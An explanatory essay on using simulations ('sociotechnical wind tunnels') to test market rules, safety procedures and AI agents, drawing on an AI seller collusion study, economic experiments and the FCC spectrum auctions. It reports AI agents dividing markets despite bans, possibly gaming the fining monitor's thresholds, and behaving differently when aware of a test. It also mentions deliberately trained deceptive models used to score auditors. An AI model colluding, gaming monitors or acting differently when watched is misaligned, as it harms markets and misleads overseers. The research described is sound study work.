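# Sociotechnical wind tunnels: testing rules, safety procedures and AI agents in simulated environments

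## What is a sociotechnical wind tunnel?

A sociotechnical wind tunnel is a controlled simulation of people, institutions and technology in which researchers try out a rule, a safety procedure or an AI system before anyone relies on it. The name comes from aeronautics, where engineers blow air over a model wing before they build the aircraft. "Sociotechnical" means that people and machines are tested together. Economists, emergency planners and civil servants ran such exercises well before large language models existed. More recent simulations often include AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, memory and messages.

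Suppose a regulator wants to stop AI agents that sell goods from colluding. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tried a rule for this purpose in a simulated market with two goods and two firms, each firm run by a language model. In every round, the models chose how much of each good to produce. An equation, rather than simulated customers, set the price of each good, which fell as total output rose. Economists call this a Cournot market. They can compute how much each firm would produce if it maximised its own profit given the other's output, which gives a baseline for spotting collusion. AI sellers in such a market tend to divide it, each concentrating on a different good, even when they cannot communicate directly.

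The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. With no rule, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the sellers' instructions lowered the share only to 44.4%. The third condition added enforcement. A program monitored the public market data, and sellers whose output suggested they had divided the market received a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Under this condition, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

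The gap is large, and it ran in the same direction in all six pairings of models. But the researchers who measured it also designed the rule. The program that imposed the fines monitored much the same quantities that they used to score collusion, so sellers who learned to stay just under its thresholds would look competitive by both measures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this kind of gaming among their study's limitations, along with its narrow market of two firms that no newcomer can enter.

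### The five parts

Any sociotechnical wind tunnel has five parts, and the collusion experiment illustrates each of them. The system under test is the rule, procedure or agent that the researchers are studying, in this case the ban or the schedule of fines. The simulated surroundings are the two firms, the two goods and the price equation. The load is whatever strains the system, here the extra profit that sellers can earn by dividing the market. The instruments record what happens. The fifth part is the claim that the test is meant to support, which here is that enforced fines suppress market division among sellers like these and a written ban does not.

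The load even appears in a formula. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from dividing the market, *p* the probability that the monitoring program catches the sellers, and *S* the loss they expect once it does. The rule should deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

If collusion is worth 100 a round and the program detects it half the time, the penalty must be at least 200. A ban without penalties sets *S* to zero, so it relies entirely on the models' inclination to follow instructions, which was weak in this experiment. A stress test, which deliberately uses conditions worse than those expected, would raise Δπ until the rule no longer prevented collusion.

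The researchers mainly used two measures. The first is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which shows how concentrated the production of a good is. It equals 0.5 when two firms share the good equally and 1 when one firm makes all of it. The second shows how far a firm specialises, by dividing the spread of its output across the two goods by its average output. The researchers compared both measures with the values that competing firms would produce, and sorted each run into one of five grades from "no evidence" of collusion to "severe".

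In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) divide controlled test environments for AI into nearly the same components, and they are strictest about the claim. They say a result should state which property the system showed, in which environment, under which assumptions, over which scenarios and with how much uncertainty. Such a result supports but does not prove a conclusion about real use. Their components also include the environment's boundary and the means of stopping a test, which both serve containment, the measures that keep actions inside the test from reaching real systems or people.

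A simulation must pass two checks, verification and validation, before its measurements can support a claim. Verification checks whether the simulation does what its designers specified, for example whether a fine is deducted from the right firm's profit. Validation compares the simulation's results with the real world for a stated use. A simulation that correctly implements a mistaken theory of markets passes verification but fails validation. External validity is the extent to which a result from the test holds outside it.

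### What researchers put in the tunnel

Researchers can test a rule or institution because they can change it while keeping the participants the same. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing the rules altered the collective outcome even though the agents' preferences, payoffs and identities stayed fixed. A test can also reveal a weakness in a rule that otherwise works. In a simulation by Aldridge, described in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), AI shopping agents competed for ten scarce headphones. Random allocation left 50.3% of the agents worse off than if they had made no deal, and a purpose-built allocation rule cut this to 15.6%. But reporting the user's preferences truthfully was not an agent's best strategy under that rule, so a real shop would need an additional incentive for honesty.

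A safety procedure is a sequence of steps for catching or containing a failure. To test one, researchers usually have to create the failure themselves. For example, they might train a model to behave deceptively and then see whether a separate team of auditors can identify it. Because the researchers know the model is deceptive, they can score the auditors' method, which would be much harder if they didn't know whether the model was honest.

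Researchers can also test the agent. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes a startup that ran five simulated societies, each controlled by a different model, with widely varying results. The model changes from run to run, so the outcome counts as evidence about the model.

The same software can serve both purposes, and the two are easy to confuse. In the collusion experiment, the written ban lowered the average collusion grade of markets run by the model Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, on a scale from 0 to 4, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 in markets run by GPT-5 Mini. A researcher who had tried the ban on only one of these models would have reported that bans help or that they backfire, depending on the model. Each average comes from 15 runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result of testing a rule always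 depends on the participants as well as the rule.

### Stand-ins and agents tested as themselves

An AI agent in a simulation may be a stand-in, a simulated actor that represents a human being, or it may represent only itself.

Researchers used simulated stand-ins for people before language models existed. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual actors follow rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. These agents need not involve AI, and a simulated commuter may be just a few lines of code. In *Exploring Interventions on Social Outcomes with In Silico, Agent-Based Experiments*, Squazzoni and Bianchi recommend such models for trying out policies when the results are hard to predict or a randomised trial on real people would be unethical.

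Language models made it possible to build simulated people who can read and write. According to Stanford's business school, Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati built a simulated social network of 20,000 AI agents that mimicked human behaviour. They showed the agents messages based on those in a Facebook experiment from the 2010 election. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built PolicySim, which lets a social media platform test its intervention policies on simulated users. The usual alternative is an A/B test, in which the platform exposes real users to the change and learns only afterwards whether it harmed them.

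In the *Magentic Marketplace* simulation, the AI agents are themselves the subject of study, not stand-ins for people. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, had AI shopping assistants search for, question and pay other AI agents that ran invented restaurants and contracting firms. All the models were severely biased towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

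The usefulness of that result depends on the role of the agents. The designer of a market for AI shoppers has learned something about the actual participants and can change how the market delivers offers. But for someone using the same agents to predict how human diners choose a restaurant, the bias is a flaw in the simulation, unless people turn out to share it to the same degree.

The two roles therefore call for different kinds of fidelity. Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real setting in the respects that matter for a given claim. A stand-in mainly needs to resemble people, and only data on people can establish that it does. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Henning and colleagues whose title states that language-model agents "do not replicate human market traders". Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* likewise finds that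 current designs need more work before they can be used reliably. Similarly, according to *GPS-Bench* (2026), stand-ins for whole institutions can interact plausibly without reproducing the actors, actions or outcomes of real policy.

An AI agent tested as itself does not need to resemble a person. If the test uses the same model, instructions and tools as the real deployment, its fidelity depends on whether the incentives, the other parties and the length of the interaction are like those the agent will meet. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for environments with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and communication channels, and for a principled account of when their results deserve trust. An agent tested this way may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently because of it, a problem called test awareness.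 The result applies to the model tested, and may not hold in a market whose sellers have moved to a newer one.

The foundation also invites work on small, inexpensive models that could serve as proxies for the most capable ones in large simulations. These proxies don't imitate humans, but there is still a question of how closely they resemble the models they replace.

Many simulations mix the roles. Behind each shopping assistant in *Magentic Marketplace* stands an invented customer, whose satisfaction the researchers calculate as

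utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the order includes every dish and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the dishes. A real diner who asked for live music might happily accept a restaurant without it, but the formula gives that order a fit of 0. The study's figures for consumer welfare depend on this formula in a way that the agents' bias towards early offers does not.

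The software also does not determine which role an agent plays. If an economist used the collusion experiment as evidence about human managers, its AI sellers would become stand-ins for those managers, even with the same code. The economist would then need to compare the AI sellers with human managers, which the original claim did not require.

### Neighbouring methods

Several established methods overlap with the idea. The nearest is the benchmark, but a benchmark scores each answer in isolation, while the surroundings in a wind tunnel respond to what is being tested. For example, *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes judging AI agents by whether they attract and keep users in a simulated market, where one round's result affects who uses which agent in the next. A digital twin copies a particular thing; Halpern (2026), in *A Government of Agents*,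 discusses the European Union's project for a twin of the entire Earth. Tabletop exercises depend on their participants, and *Rehearsing the Future*, which presents a single-player digital version, asks whether such a version can capture what emerges among several players.

| Method | What happens in it | What it is good for | How a sociotechnical wind tunnel differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A system completes fixed tasks under a fixed scoring rule | Comparing systems on a narrow ability | The surroundings react to what the system does |
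| Digital twin | A virtual model tracks a particular asset or process through data links | Monitoring, replay and "what if" questions | It can represent a market or rule that does not exist yet |
| Cyber range | Attackers and defenders meet on an isolated network | Finding security failures and practising recovery | It includes incentives and institutions as well as networks |
| Tabletop exercise | People play their own or other roles through an invented crisis | Exposing gaps in plans and confusion over who decides | It can run many times with one condition changed |
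| Regulatory sandbox | A firm tries a real product under a regulator's supervision | Teaching the regulator and documenting a limited trial | It needs no real customers, and it confers no legal permission |

The boundaries between these methods are loose. Singh and colleagues point out that the same platform may be a simulator for one claim and a benchmark for another, and that a serious evaluation may combine several methods.

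### Where the name comes from

The term "sociotechnical" goes back to British coal mining after the Second World War. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, recount how a mine owner brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns wiped out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute interviewed the miners and found that the old method had organised them into small, stable teams, paid by the weight of coal they dug. The machines broke up these teams and took away the miners' pride and rivalry, an effect that a test of the machines alone would have missed. The researchers concluded that they had to understand the machinery and the social life of the mine as a single "socio-technical system".

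The wind-tunnel comparison developed separately in at least three fields. In policy foresight, where officials prepare for several possible futures, "windtunnelling" is done on paper. A British government template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), is a grid of policy options against scenarios, and the user marks each combination "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work".

Experimental economists use "wind tunnel" to mean something closer to a laboratory. Giberson, in *Applying Experimental Economics to Policy Design*, quotes Steffen Huck and Jean-Robert Tyran, who want governments to try out policies in small experiments first, "like wind tunnels are used in car and plane design". Giberson says experimentalists often use this analogy, and he thinks it is apt. In his view, a laboratory market is useful because it shows the effect of a controlled change in a setting simple enough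 to understand, and it doesn't have to duplicate the real market to do so.

In AI safety, the wind tunnel comparison has been used more narrowly. Aerospace engineers test rocket components in wind tunnels and pressure chambers because launches are expensive. Similarly, developers who cannot directly check whether a very capable model is honest could check whether their methods keep models honest on questions that people can still grade. This tests the methods more than any one model, and it need not involve simulating a society.

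People who build simulations of society also disagree about what the wind tunnel analogy implies. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends using simulation to test regulatory ideas before they take effect, but explicitly to reveal unintended consequences, not to make predictions. Huang and colleagues claim more for PolicySim, describing its feedback as closely mirroring the real world. This stronger claim needs much stronger evidence, because a simulation can expose a loophole in a rule even if all its quantities are wrong, whereas a forecast of how much harm the rule will prevent depends on those quantities.

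"Sociotechnical wind tunnel" is not an established term and has no settled definition or single origin. It could describe a grid on paper or a market of AI sellers, so anyone who uses it should say what is being tested, in what environment and under what stresses, and which claim the result is meant to support.

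## What makes a physical wind tunnel reliable, and how much of that holds for a society?

Early tests on model wings sometimes gave aircraft designers badly wrong results. In *On a New Type of Wind Tunnel*, Munk (1921) conceded that critics who thought the tests worthless for design had some justification, because the model and the aircraft behaved differently in important cases. He explained why they differed and proposed a remedy. His explanation is a useful standard for judging whether a simulation of society can be called a wind tunnel.

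### Why a small wing can predict a large one

The trouble is that the air does not shrink with the model. As NASA explains in its introduction to the subject, air sticks to the surface of a wing and creates a boundary layer, which in effect changes the wing's shape. How this layer behaves depends on the balance between the air's inertia and its viscosity, or stickiness. The Reynolds number expresses that balance:

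Re = ρVL/μ,

where ρ is the density of the air, *V* its speed, *L* a length such as the width of the wing, and μ the viscosity. It comes from dividing one force by the other. The inertial force on a small volume of air is proportional to ρ*V*²/*L* and the viscous force to μ*V*/*L*², so their ratio is ρ*VL*/μ. The units cancel, which means that the number is the same in feet as in metres.

The Mach number, *M* = *V*/*a*, is the ratio of the air's speed, *V*, to the speed of sound, *a*. It matters because fast-moving air compresses, and near the speed of sound it forms shock waves that alter lift and drag. If the model has the same shape as the aircraft and both numbers are the same for the model and the aircraft, the air should flow around the two in the same pattern. Engineers call this dynamic similarity, and the numbers that have to match are called similarity parameters.

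Take a wing that measures 2 m from front to back (its chord), on an aircraft flying at 60 m/s. Near sea level, ρ is about 1.2 kg/m³ and μ about 0.000018 kg/(m·s), so

Re = 1.2 × 60 × 2 / 0.000018 = 8 million.

An aircraft flying at 60 m/s has a Mach number of about 0.18, because sound travels at roughly 330 m/s. A one-tenth model has a chord of 0.2 m, so at the same speed its Reynolds number is 800,000, compared with 8 million for the full-size aircraft. To reach 8 million by speed alone, the engineers would have to blow the air at 600 m/s. At that speed, Mach 1.8, shock waves would form that don't occur around the real aircraft.

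Munk's remedy was to compress the air, which raises its density but not its viscosity. At ten times the normal density, the model reaches a Reynolds number of 8 million at 60 m/s. Compression at a constant temperature barely changes the speed of sound, so the Mach number stays at 0.18. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, engineers must increase the density by the same factor by which they shrink the model. With both numbers matched, lift is proportional to ρ*V*²*L*², so engineers can convert the forces they measure on the model to full scale. The full-size wing has a hundred times the area of the model in air a tenth as dense, so it produces ten times the lift.

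Munk worked for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor, which had a tunnel of this kind running in 1922. NASA's history calls its results remarkable. According to *Variable Density Tunnel, Being Used by NASA Staff*, a caption in the US military image archive DVIDS, results from scale models agreed with those from full-size aircraft for the first time.

Engineers cannot always match every parameter in a wind tunnel test. Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel* explains that in high-speed tests at ordinary pressure, they match the Mach number and correct the data for the Reynolds number afterwards, because long experience has shown that a Reynolds number mismatch is easier to correct than a Mach number mismatch. But the National Academies' *Aeronautical Speed Regimes and Test Parameters* warns that combining one test at the right Reynolds number with another at the right Mach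 number works much less well than a single test that matches both.

Even with the right numbers, the tunnel walls make air flow differently around a model than around an aircraft in flight. The walls stop the air from spreading out around the model, so it speeds up as it passes. They also restrict the downward flow behind a lifting wing, which makes the wing look more efficient than it is. Engineers calculate both effects from the dimensions of the model and tunnel, and correct for them. Turbulence also causes errors, and Munk noted that an older tunnel at Göttingen in Germany had far too much of it. To judge how much such errors mattered, he compared tests from different tunnels. Most results from two Göttingen tunnels agreed well when the Reynolds numbers were equal.

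### Four conditions, applied to a society

Engineers trust wind tunnels because four conditions hold. They know the equations that govern the flow, and they can measure the ratios that must match between the model and the full-size aircraft. The wing does not react to being tested. They have also compared tunnel results with flight many times. A society falls short on all four conditions, to varying degrees.

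The equations are useful even when nobody can solve them, because they show which quantities affect the flow and therefore which ratios must match. Munk could argue on physical grounds that a mismatch in Mach number did little harm at low speeds. Social scientists have equations too, but people's behaviour often departs from them. Li, Haan and colleagues (2025), in *A wind tunnel test of wind farm auctions*, studied what happens when a government guarantees wind farm operators a price. The guarantee had no effect in their theoretical analysis but appeared to improve efficiency in their laboratory auctions. The theory was missing something that influenced the bidders, and researchers cannot use such a theory to identify everything that a simulation has to match.

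Measurement is often easier in a simulation than in the real world. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built a market of AI sellers and could count how often their program caught sellers who had divided the market. A competition authority can't do this for real cartels, because the ones it misses don't appear in its records.

Researchers can check a simulation against reality more often for some systems than for others. A social media platform that adjusts its feed every week can compare each prediction with what its users then do. A country may reform its pensions once in a generation, and by the next reform its population and economy will have changed.

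The remaining condition, that the test object does not react, causes the most trouble, because people and firms, unlike a wing, have expectations about the future and act on them.

### The Lucas critique

Economists in the 1970s tested policies by simulation. They estimated from past data how households and firms responded to income, prices and taxes, then changed the policy in the model and left the estimated responses as they were. The economist Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued in 1976 that this procedure was invalid. He wrote the standard model as

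*y*ₜ₊₁ = F(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* the policy, ε a random shock, and θ a set of numbers that describe how people behave. The procedure assumes that θ stays the same whatever the policy. But people decide how to act partly based on the policy they expect, so changing *x* can change θ.

Suppose a government refunds part of the cost of new machinery through a tax credit. If firms believe the credit is permanent, they have little reason to hurry, because a machine bought next year will earn the same refund. If they expect it to end within the year, they will bring their purchases forward. Lucas showed that, in a simple model, the extra capital firms want when the credit comes into force is proportional to

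1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − δ),

where *r* is the cost of capital, δ the rate at which machines wear out, *p* the chance that an existing credit continues next year, and *q* the chance that an absent credit returns. He set *r* at 0.14 and δ at 0.15. For a permanent credit that firms never expected (*p* = 1, *q* = 0), the expression equals 0.29. For a credit that lasts one year and returns on average after five years without it (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.2), it equals 1.31. The same refund therefore has about 4.5 times the effect that economists would predict if they treated it as permanent. Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller in a model where firms took longer to adjust, but still large.

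He did not deny that the models of his time made good short-term forecasts, but he argued that such forecasts were no evidence that the models could compare policies. The same applies to a sociotechnical wind tunnel. Suppose researchers build an agent-based model of commuters and fit it to traffic data from before a city introduced a congestion charge. The model might reproduce the old traffic perfectly and still be wrong about the charge's effect, because the simulated commuters follow habits that real commuters would change once they had to pay.

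Simulations whose actors can work out a new response are less vulnerable. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* proposes such a repair, in which people's expectations adjust to whatever policy the economist simulates. The AI sellers in the collusion experiment could also change their output once the program began to fine them. But simulated actors may not adapt as real ones would. The real participants also have to understand the rule. Lucas thought economists could predict responses to stable, well-understood rules, but not to a series of unannounced decisions.

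### When a prediction changes the outcome

The Lucas critique concerns people's reactions to a policy. People may also react to a published prediction about the policy, and their reactions can change the outcome being predicted. This problem is known as reflexivity.

Imagine that 1,000 cars would normally cross a bridge on a Friday evening. A traffic office publishes a forecast of *f* cars, and some drivers who read it stay away, so only 1,000 − 0.5*f* cars cross. If the office forecasts 1,000 cars, 500 cross. If it lowers the next forecast to 500, 750 cross. The only forecast that comes true is about 667, since 1,000 − 0.5 × 667 is also about 667. The office could calculate this if it knew how drivers responded to forecasts, but it could not learn that from evenings without a forecast. In other cases, a forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts, as when a prediction that a bank will fail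 leads its customers to withdraw their money.

Publishing the results of a wing test has no effect on the wing, but publishing a test of a market rule can show sellers how to stay just below the threshold for a fine. An AI agent may also react to the test itself.

### Does a mechanism carry over from the laboratory?

Experimental economists answer much of this by arguing that an experiment only has to reproduce the mechanism being studied, such as the way a voting procedure turns preferences into a decision.

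Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, used the term parallelism for the principle that what researchers establish about people and markets in a laboratory also applies elsewhere if the relevant conditions are similar. He compared this to the assumption that the physical laws we observe on Earth also hold in the stars. When critics called an experiment unrealistic because it lacked some feature, he replied that the theory often lacked it too and was then equally at fault. He also asked for field data showing that the feature mattered, and dismissed the criticism as speculation without such data.

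Smith illustrated the point with experiments by Fouraker and Siegel, which were informative because they used a kind of market that is rare in reality, with two or three sellers of identical goods. Prices in the laboratory tended to fall to the competitive level, leaving the sellers little profit. Smith took this as a possible explanation of why real firms work so hard to make their products different from their rivals'.

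Huck and Tyran's *Experimental economics and policy design*, published by VoxEU, describes an experiment relevant to regulation. Buyers in their laboratory markets discovered a good's quality only after paying for it, so sellers could cheat. Letting buyers choose their sellers greatly improved efficiency, because sellers who cheated lost customers. Adding price competition then reduced efficiency. Because the researchers kept everything else the same, they could attribute each change in efficiency to the form of competition. They acknowledged that people can always dispute whether a laboratory market captures the essential features of a natural one.

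*Dimensions of Parallelism* (Plott, 1986) shows what it takes to apply such a result to a particular event. A flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft. One member arranged the order of the votes so that the club would pick the fleet he preferred, and it did. To find out whether the order could have been responsible, Plott and Michael Levine paid volunteers to vote on options labelled only with letters. The payments gave the volunteers preferences much like those the club's members had reported in a questionnaire. When the researchers changed the order of the votes but kept the preferences the same, the outcome changed.

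To conclude that the same thing happened in the club, we must assume that its members had preferences close to those in the experiment, and that those preferences determined their votes in the same way. Researchers can test different preferences in further experiments, but the link between preferences and votes depends on a theory of behaviour, and Plott accepted that how far to trust that theory was a matter of judgement.

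The philosopher Francesco Guala has been a prominent critic of the view that this problem belongs mainly to the theorists. In *Experiments in Economics*, Guala and Mittone point out that economic laws, unlike the basic laws of physics, hold only under certain institutions. For example, supply and demand do not set prices in a centrally planned economy. They also reject Smith's reply that an experiment need be no richer than the theory it tests. Their reason is that economic models do not list all the conditions they need to work. Applying a laboratory result to the world is therefore a further inference, which may fail even if the experiment was flawless. Mayo (2008) makes the related point about the burden of proof that critics' inability to say why a laboratory result would fail outside is not evidence that it will hold.

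Guala and Mittone propose that researchers choose a specific real setting, look for ways it differs from the experiment that might matter, and add those features to see whether the result survives. If business people might behave differently from students, for example, researchers should recruit business people. They can start with a bare experiment and gradually make it more like the real setting, much as drug researchers move from animals to humans. Each added detail makes it harder to tell what caused the result, so no single experiment can be both simple and realistic. Another option is sometimes to make the real institution resemble the experiment, as American regulators did when they auctioned radio spectrum.

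Other philosophers and economists dispute this account. Gadenne (2013), in *External Validity and the New Inductivism in Experimental Economics*, defends the older view that scientists deduce predictions from hypotheses and test them, and criticises giving inductive generalisation a central role. Martin Jones argues in *External validity and libraries of phenomena* that Guala's conclusions could seriously undermine experimental economics. Guala defended his position in *The Role of Experiments in Economics* (2014), where he treats the inference from an experiment to the real world as an argument by analogy. He had argued earlier, in *On the scope of experiments in economics* (2002), that the problem of external validity can in principle be solved.

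Much of the dispute depends on how specific the claim is. Plott describes a case in which railway companies wanted the US government to make barge operators publish their prices, arguing that this would increase competition. If the railways had relied on a theory that published prices always increase competition, a single laboratory market in which published prices reduced competition would have refuted it. Plott used experiments this way to make advocates of a general theory explain why it should work in a complicated industry when it fails in a simple market. But to predict how published prices would affect barge traffic on the Mississippi, a researcher would need the further inference that Guala and Mittone describe.

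Researchers who run a field trial instead of a laboratory experiment still have to make that inference. *The case for laboratory experiments in behavioural public policy (2018)* argues that people often wrongly assume field trials generalise better. A laboratory experiment can isolate the psychological mechanism behind an effect, and knowing the mechanism helps researchers judge where else the effect might occur.

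### What would have to match?

The barge study also suggests what similarity parameters for a society might look like. Plott and his colleague built a laboratory market to resemble barge shipping on a stretch of the Mississippi. They matched the number of participants, the relative sizes of buyers and sellers, and the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in purchases when the price changes by one per cent. Relative size and elasticity have no units, like the Reynolds number.

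Researchers could define similar ratios for other simulations. The following are candidates, not established parameters.

| What should match | A possible measure | How a mismatch could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Expected penalty divided by the gain from breaking the rule | A rule that deters cheating in the simulation may be too weak in reality |
| Information | Share of participants who know the rule and each other's prices | Simulated sellers may coordinate using facts that real sellers lack |
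| Speed | Time the regulator needs to respond, divided by the time sellers need to change tactics | The simulated regulator may catch conduct that a real one would always be too late to stop |
| Mix of actors | Share of trade that each type of participant handles | A few aggressive sellers may change how everyone else behaves |

The incentive ratio works much like the scaled-down wing. Suppose collusion in a simulated market earns sellers 100 a round, and they face a fine of 400 with a 50% chance of detection. The expected penalty is 200, or twice the gain. In a real market where collusion earns 100,000, a fine of 400,000 with the same chance of detection gives the same ratio. If only this ratio mattered, results from the small market would predict those in the large one. But a manager who would ignore a fine of 400 may fear one of 400,000 that could bankrupt the company. In that case, the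 fine relative to the company's wealth has to match too, and other ratios that nobody has thought of may also matter.

Plott's matching was meant to leave opponents as few grounds as possible for dismissing the results, and it does not settle whether such a list is sufficient. He observed that every remaining difference could become the basis of a new objection. Aeronautical engineers can use the equations of flow to rule out most such objections. Without equations of that quality, researchers have to show that their chosen ratios predict what happens in real settings, preferably ones they did not use to build the simulation.

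Simulations usually show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Bart Wilson describes an experiment on petrol prices in Ethos' *Auctions, Market Experiments and Public Policy* (2009). People played refiners and station owners, and computer programs bought the petrol. Some stations stood close together and others were isolated. When the researchers banned refiners from charging different prices in different areas, consumers were worse off and the stations earned three times as much. Refiners had raised their single price to profit from the isolated stations, which could afford it. The same could happen in any city with a similar layout, but the threefold increase depends on the grid and the programmed buyers used in the experiment. Smith concluded that governments should not ban regional pricing, which is a strong recommendation to base on one artificial layout.

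Even matched ratios may not determine the outcome. Munk found that air can sometimes flow around a body in more than one way at the same Reynolds number, depending on whether the body was tilted more or less steeply just before. Markets may also depend on their history. Sellers who have already divided a market might keep to their arrangement under a rule that would have prevented them from forming it. Researchers can check for this by starting some runs with an established cartel and others with competing sellers. If the rule works only when sellers start out competing, it may be of little use to a regulator whose market is already divided.

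## How have market rules and banks been tested in simulation?

Researchers can compare a simulated test of a market rule with what happens once the real rule takes effect. They could do this for the US radio spectrum auctions of the 1990s and for the Nasdaq stock market's switch to decimal share prices in 2001. Bank stress tests allow a less direct comparison, because they project losses in a hypothetical crisis that may never happen. For each case, this section describes what the researchers simulated, who or what represented the real actors, what the test predicted and what then happened.

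### The spectrum auctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies in the United States, long awarded most licences after hearings. From the 1980s it could also use lotteries, and in 1993 Congress authorised auctions. Some auctions in other countries had already gone badly. Alexandrova and Northcott recount in *Progress in Economics* that New Zealand sold licences in the early 1990s in auctions with no minimum price, where the winner paid the second-highest bid. A student bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid nothing, because nobody else had bid. In Australia, an unknown bidder beat the large media companies in 1993 and then defaulted without penalty.

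The FCC had a harder problem, because it wanted to sell thousands of licences and many were worth more together. Suppose a phone company values a Chicago licence at 50 and a Minneapolis licence at 30, but the pair at 100, because it can serve neighbouring areas more cheaply. If it pays 40 for Minneapolis and a rival then wins Chicago, it has overpaid by 10. One remedy is package bidding, in which the company makes a single bid for the pair and wins both licences or neither. Another is to sell all the licences at once over many rounds, so that companies can watch the prices and change their plans.

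Economic theory could not settle such choices. In an open auction, bidders learn from their rivals' bids, which makes them less afraid of overestimating a licence's value but also helps them collude. Economists had models of both effects but did not know which was larger. They also had hardly any models of auctions with more than one item, and none of the auction as a whole.

The FCC chose a simultaneous auction with open bids on individual licences. A company that stopped bidding lost the right to bid later unless it used one of its five waivers. Each new bid had to exceed the last by a set minimum, which ranged from 5% to 20%. The full rules took up more than 130 pages.

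Charles Plott, who had run the barge experiment, tested these arrangements at the California Institute of Technology. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) describes three uses of the experiments: testing broad rules while the FCC was still writing them, developing the software, and helping to manage the first auctions and interpret their results.

Caltech students played the phone companies, and the researchers assigned each student a value for every licence. They could then measure the auction's efficiency, which is the total value of the licences to their winners divided by the highest total any allocation could achieve. If a single licence is worth 100 to one student and 80 to another, and the second student wins it, the auction is 80% efficient. Nobody can calculate this for a real auction, because companies keep their valuations secret.

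Alexandrova and Northcott describe three stages of testing the software. First, the students took part in auctions on the FCC's actual software. Plott's team then hired the same students to try to derail the auction, for example by withdrawing and starting to bid again, and paid them to keep diaries of what happened. Finally, a separate program used the data from these auctions to repeat every calculation the FCC's program was supposed to make, which exposed errors in the original.

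The experiments revealed behaviour that theorists had not predicted. In auctions where the price rose continuously until only one bidder remained, some students stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning a licence they did not want. The resulting price bubbles were larger when bidders could see that their rivals were still in. Hiding that information might not be enough, since bidders in the same room could work it out from the click of a key. The effect of one rule also tended to depend on the other rules and on details of the software, so Plott's team tested the rules and software together and repeated the tests after every significant change.

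According to Caltech, Plott found a flaw in the bidding software shortly before the first auction and gave the FCC a manual backup. The university has an interest in the story, but finding such a flaw requires much weaker assumptions than predicting prices, because a program that miscalculates a student's bid can miscalculate a phone company's bid in the same way.

The first auction, in July 1994, ran smoothly. Plott sat on a committee that advised the FCC on whether to intervene during bidding. His experiments had shown that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the committee could safely change it. The FCC held seven auctions between 1994 and 1996 and raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected.

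The revenue alone is weak evidence about the rules, because it also reflects how much companies wanted to offer mobile phone services. Alexandrova and Northcott give better evidence that the auction was efficient. Similar licences sold for similar prices, many bidders assembled the regional groups they wanted, and companies resold few licences in the following years. The researchers had also run laboratory auctions under conditions as close as possible to those of the real auction. Prices followed very similar paths in both, and because the laboratory prices were efficient, the researchers argued that the real prices were too. This argument is weaker than a direct measurement, because the researchers had to guess the companies' valuations when they set up the comparison.

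Giberson's *FCC Auction Design* summarises a review by the experimental economists David Porter and Vernon Smith of the FCC's first 12 years of auctions. Companies had used bids to signal to rivals or retaliate against them, and had sometimes raised prices by far more than the rules required. Porter and Smith wrote that this may have surprised the FCC, but that experimenters had seen it many times in the laboratory. They also criticised the FCC for responding with new, untested rules.

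The FCC continued to use experiments. Cybernomics' *Plan and Procedures for the Experimental Testing of the FCC Package Bidding* set out a test of a proposed auction with package bidding. Human bidders would earn more if they bid successfully and would receive a bounty for each software error they found. Another series of experiments, which the FCC (2007) published, compared several auction formats in a laboratory market with 7 bidders and 18 licences.

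### Who deserves the credit?

John McMillan and Preston McAfee, two theorists who worked on the auctions, gave much of the credit to game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. They wrote that the FCC chose its new kind of auction because theorists had predicted that it would make bidding more competitive and match licences with companies better. McMillan accepted that theory had limits and that the designers had also relied on judgement.

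Alexandrova and Northcott argue that the experiments, rather than the theory, justified the final design. The models assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and their results depended on these assumptions, which nobody knew how to relax. In their view, such a model is an "open formula", which supplies only an incomplete claim, such as "open auctions prevent overbidding under conditions …". Plott's experiments completed the claim by finding one combination of rules and software under which it was true. They say the design would still have been impossible without the theory, which suggested which claims were worth testing.

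If a rule's effect depends on the whole package, as this account holds, success in one auction is weak evidence that the same rule will work in another with different software or a different mix of bidders.

In *A Tale of Two Auctions*, Nik-Khah (2008) uses the FCC's archives to raise a different objection. He argues that most published accounts came from participants, who claimed credit for the auctions' performance but left out the role of commercial money. In his view, how companies funded economic research determined how far economists took part and what they contributed. The FCC had hired McMillan, but McAfee worked for Airtouch Communications, a potential bidder. A company that expects to bid has a reason to pay for arguments for rules that suit it.

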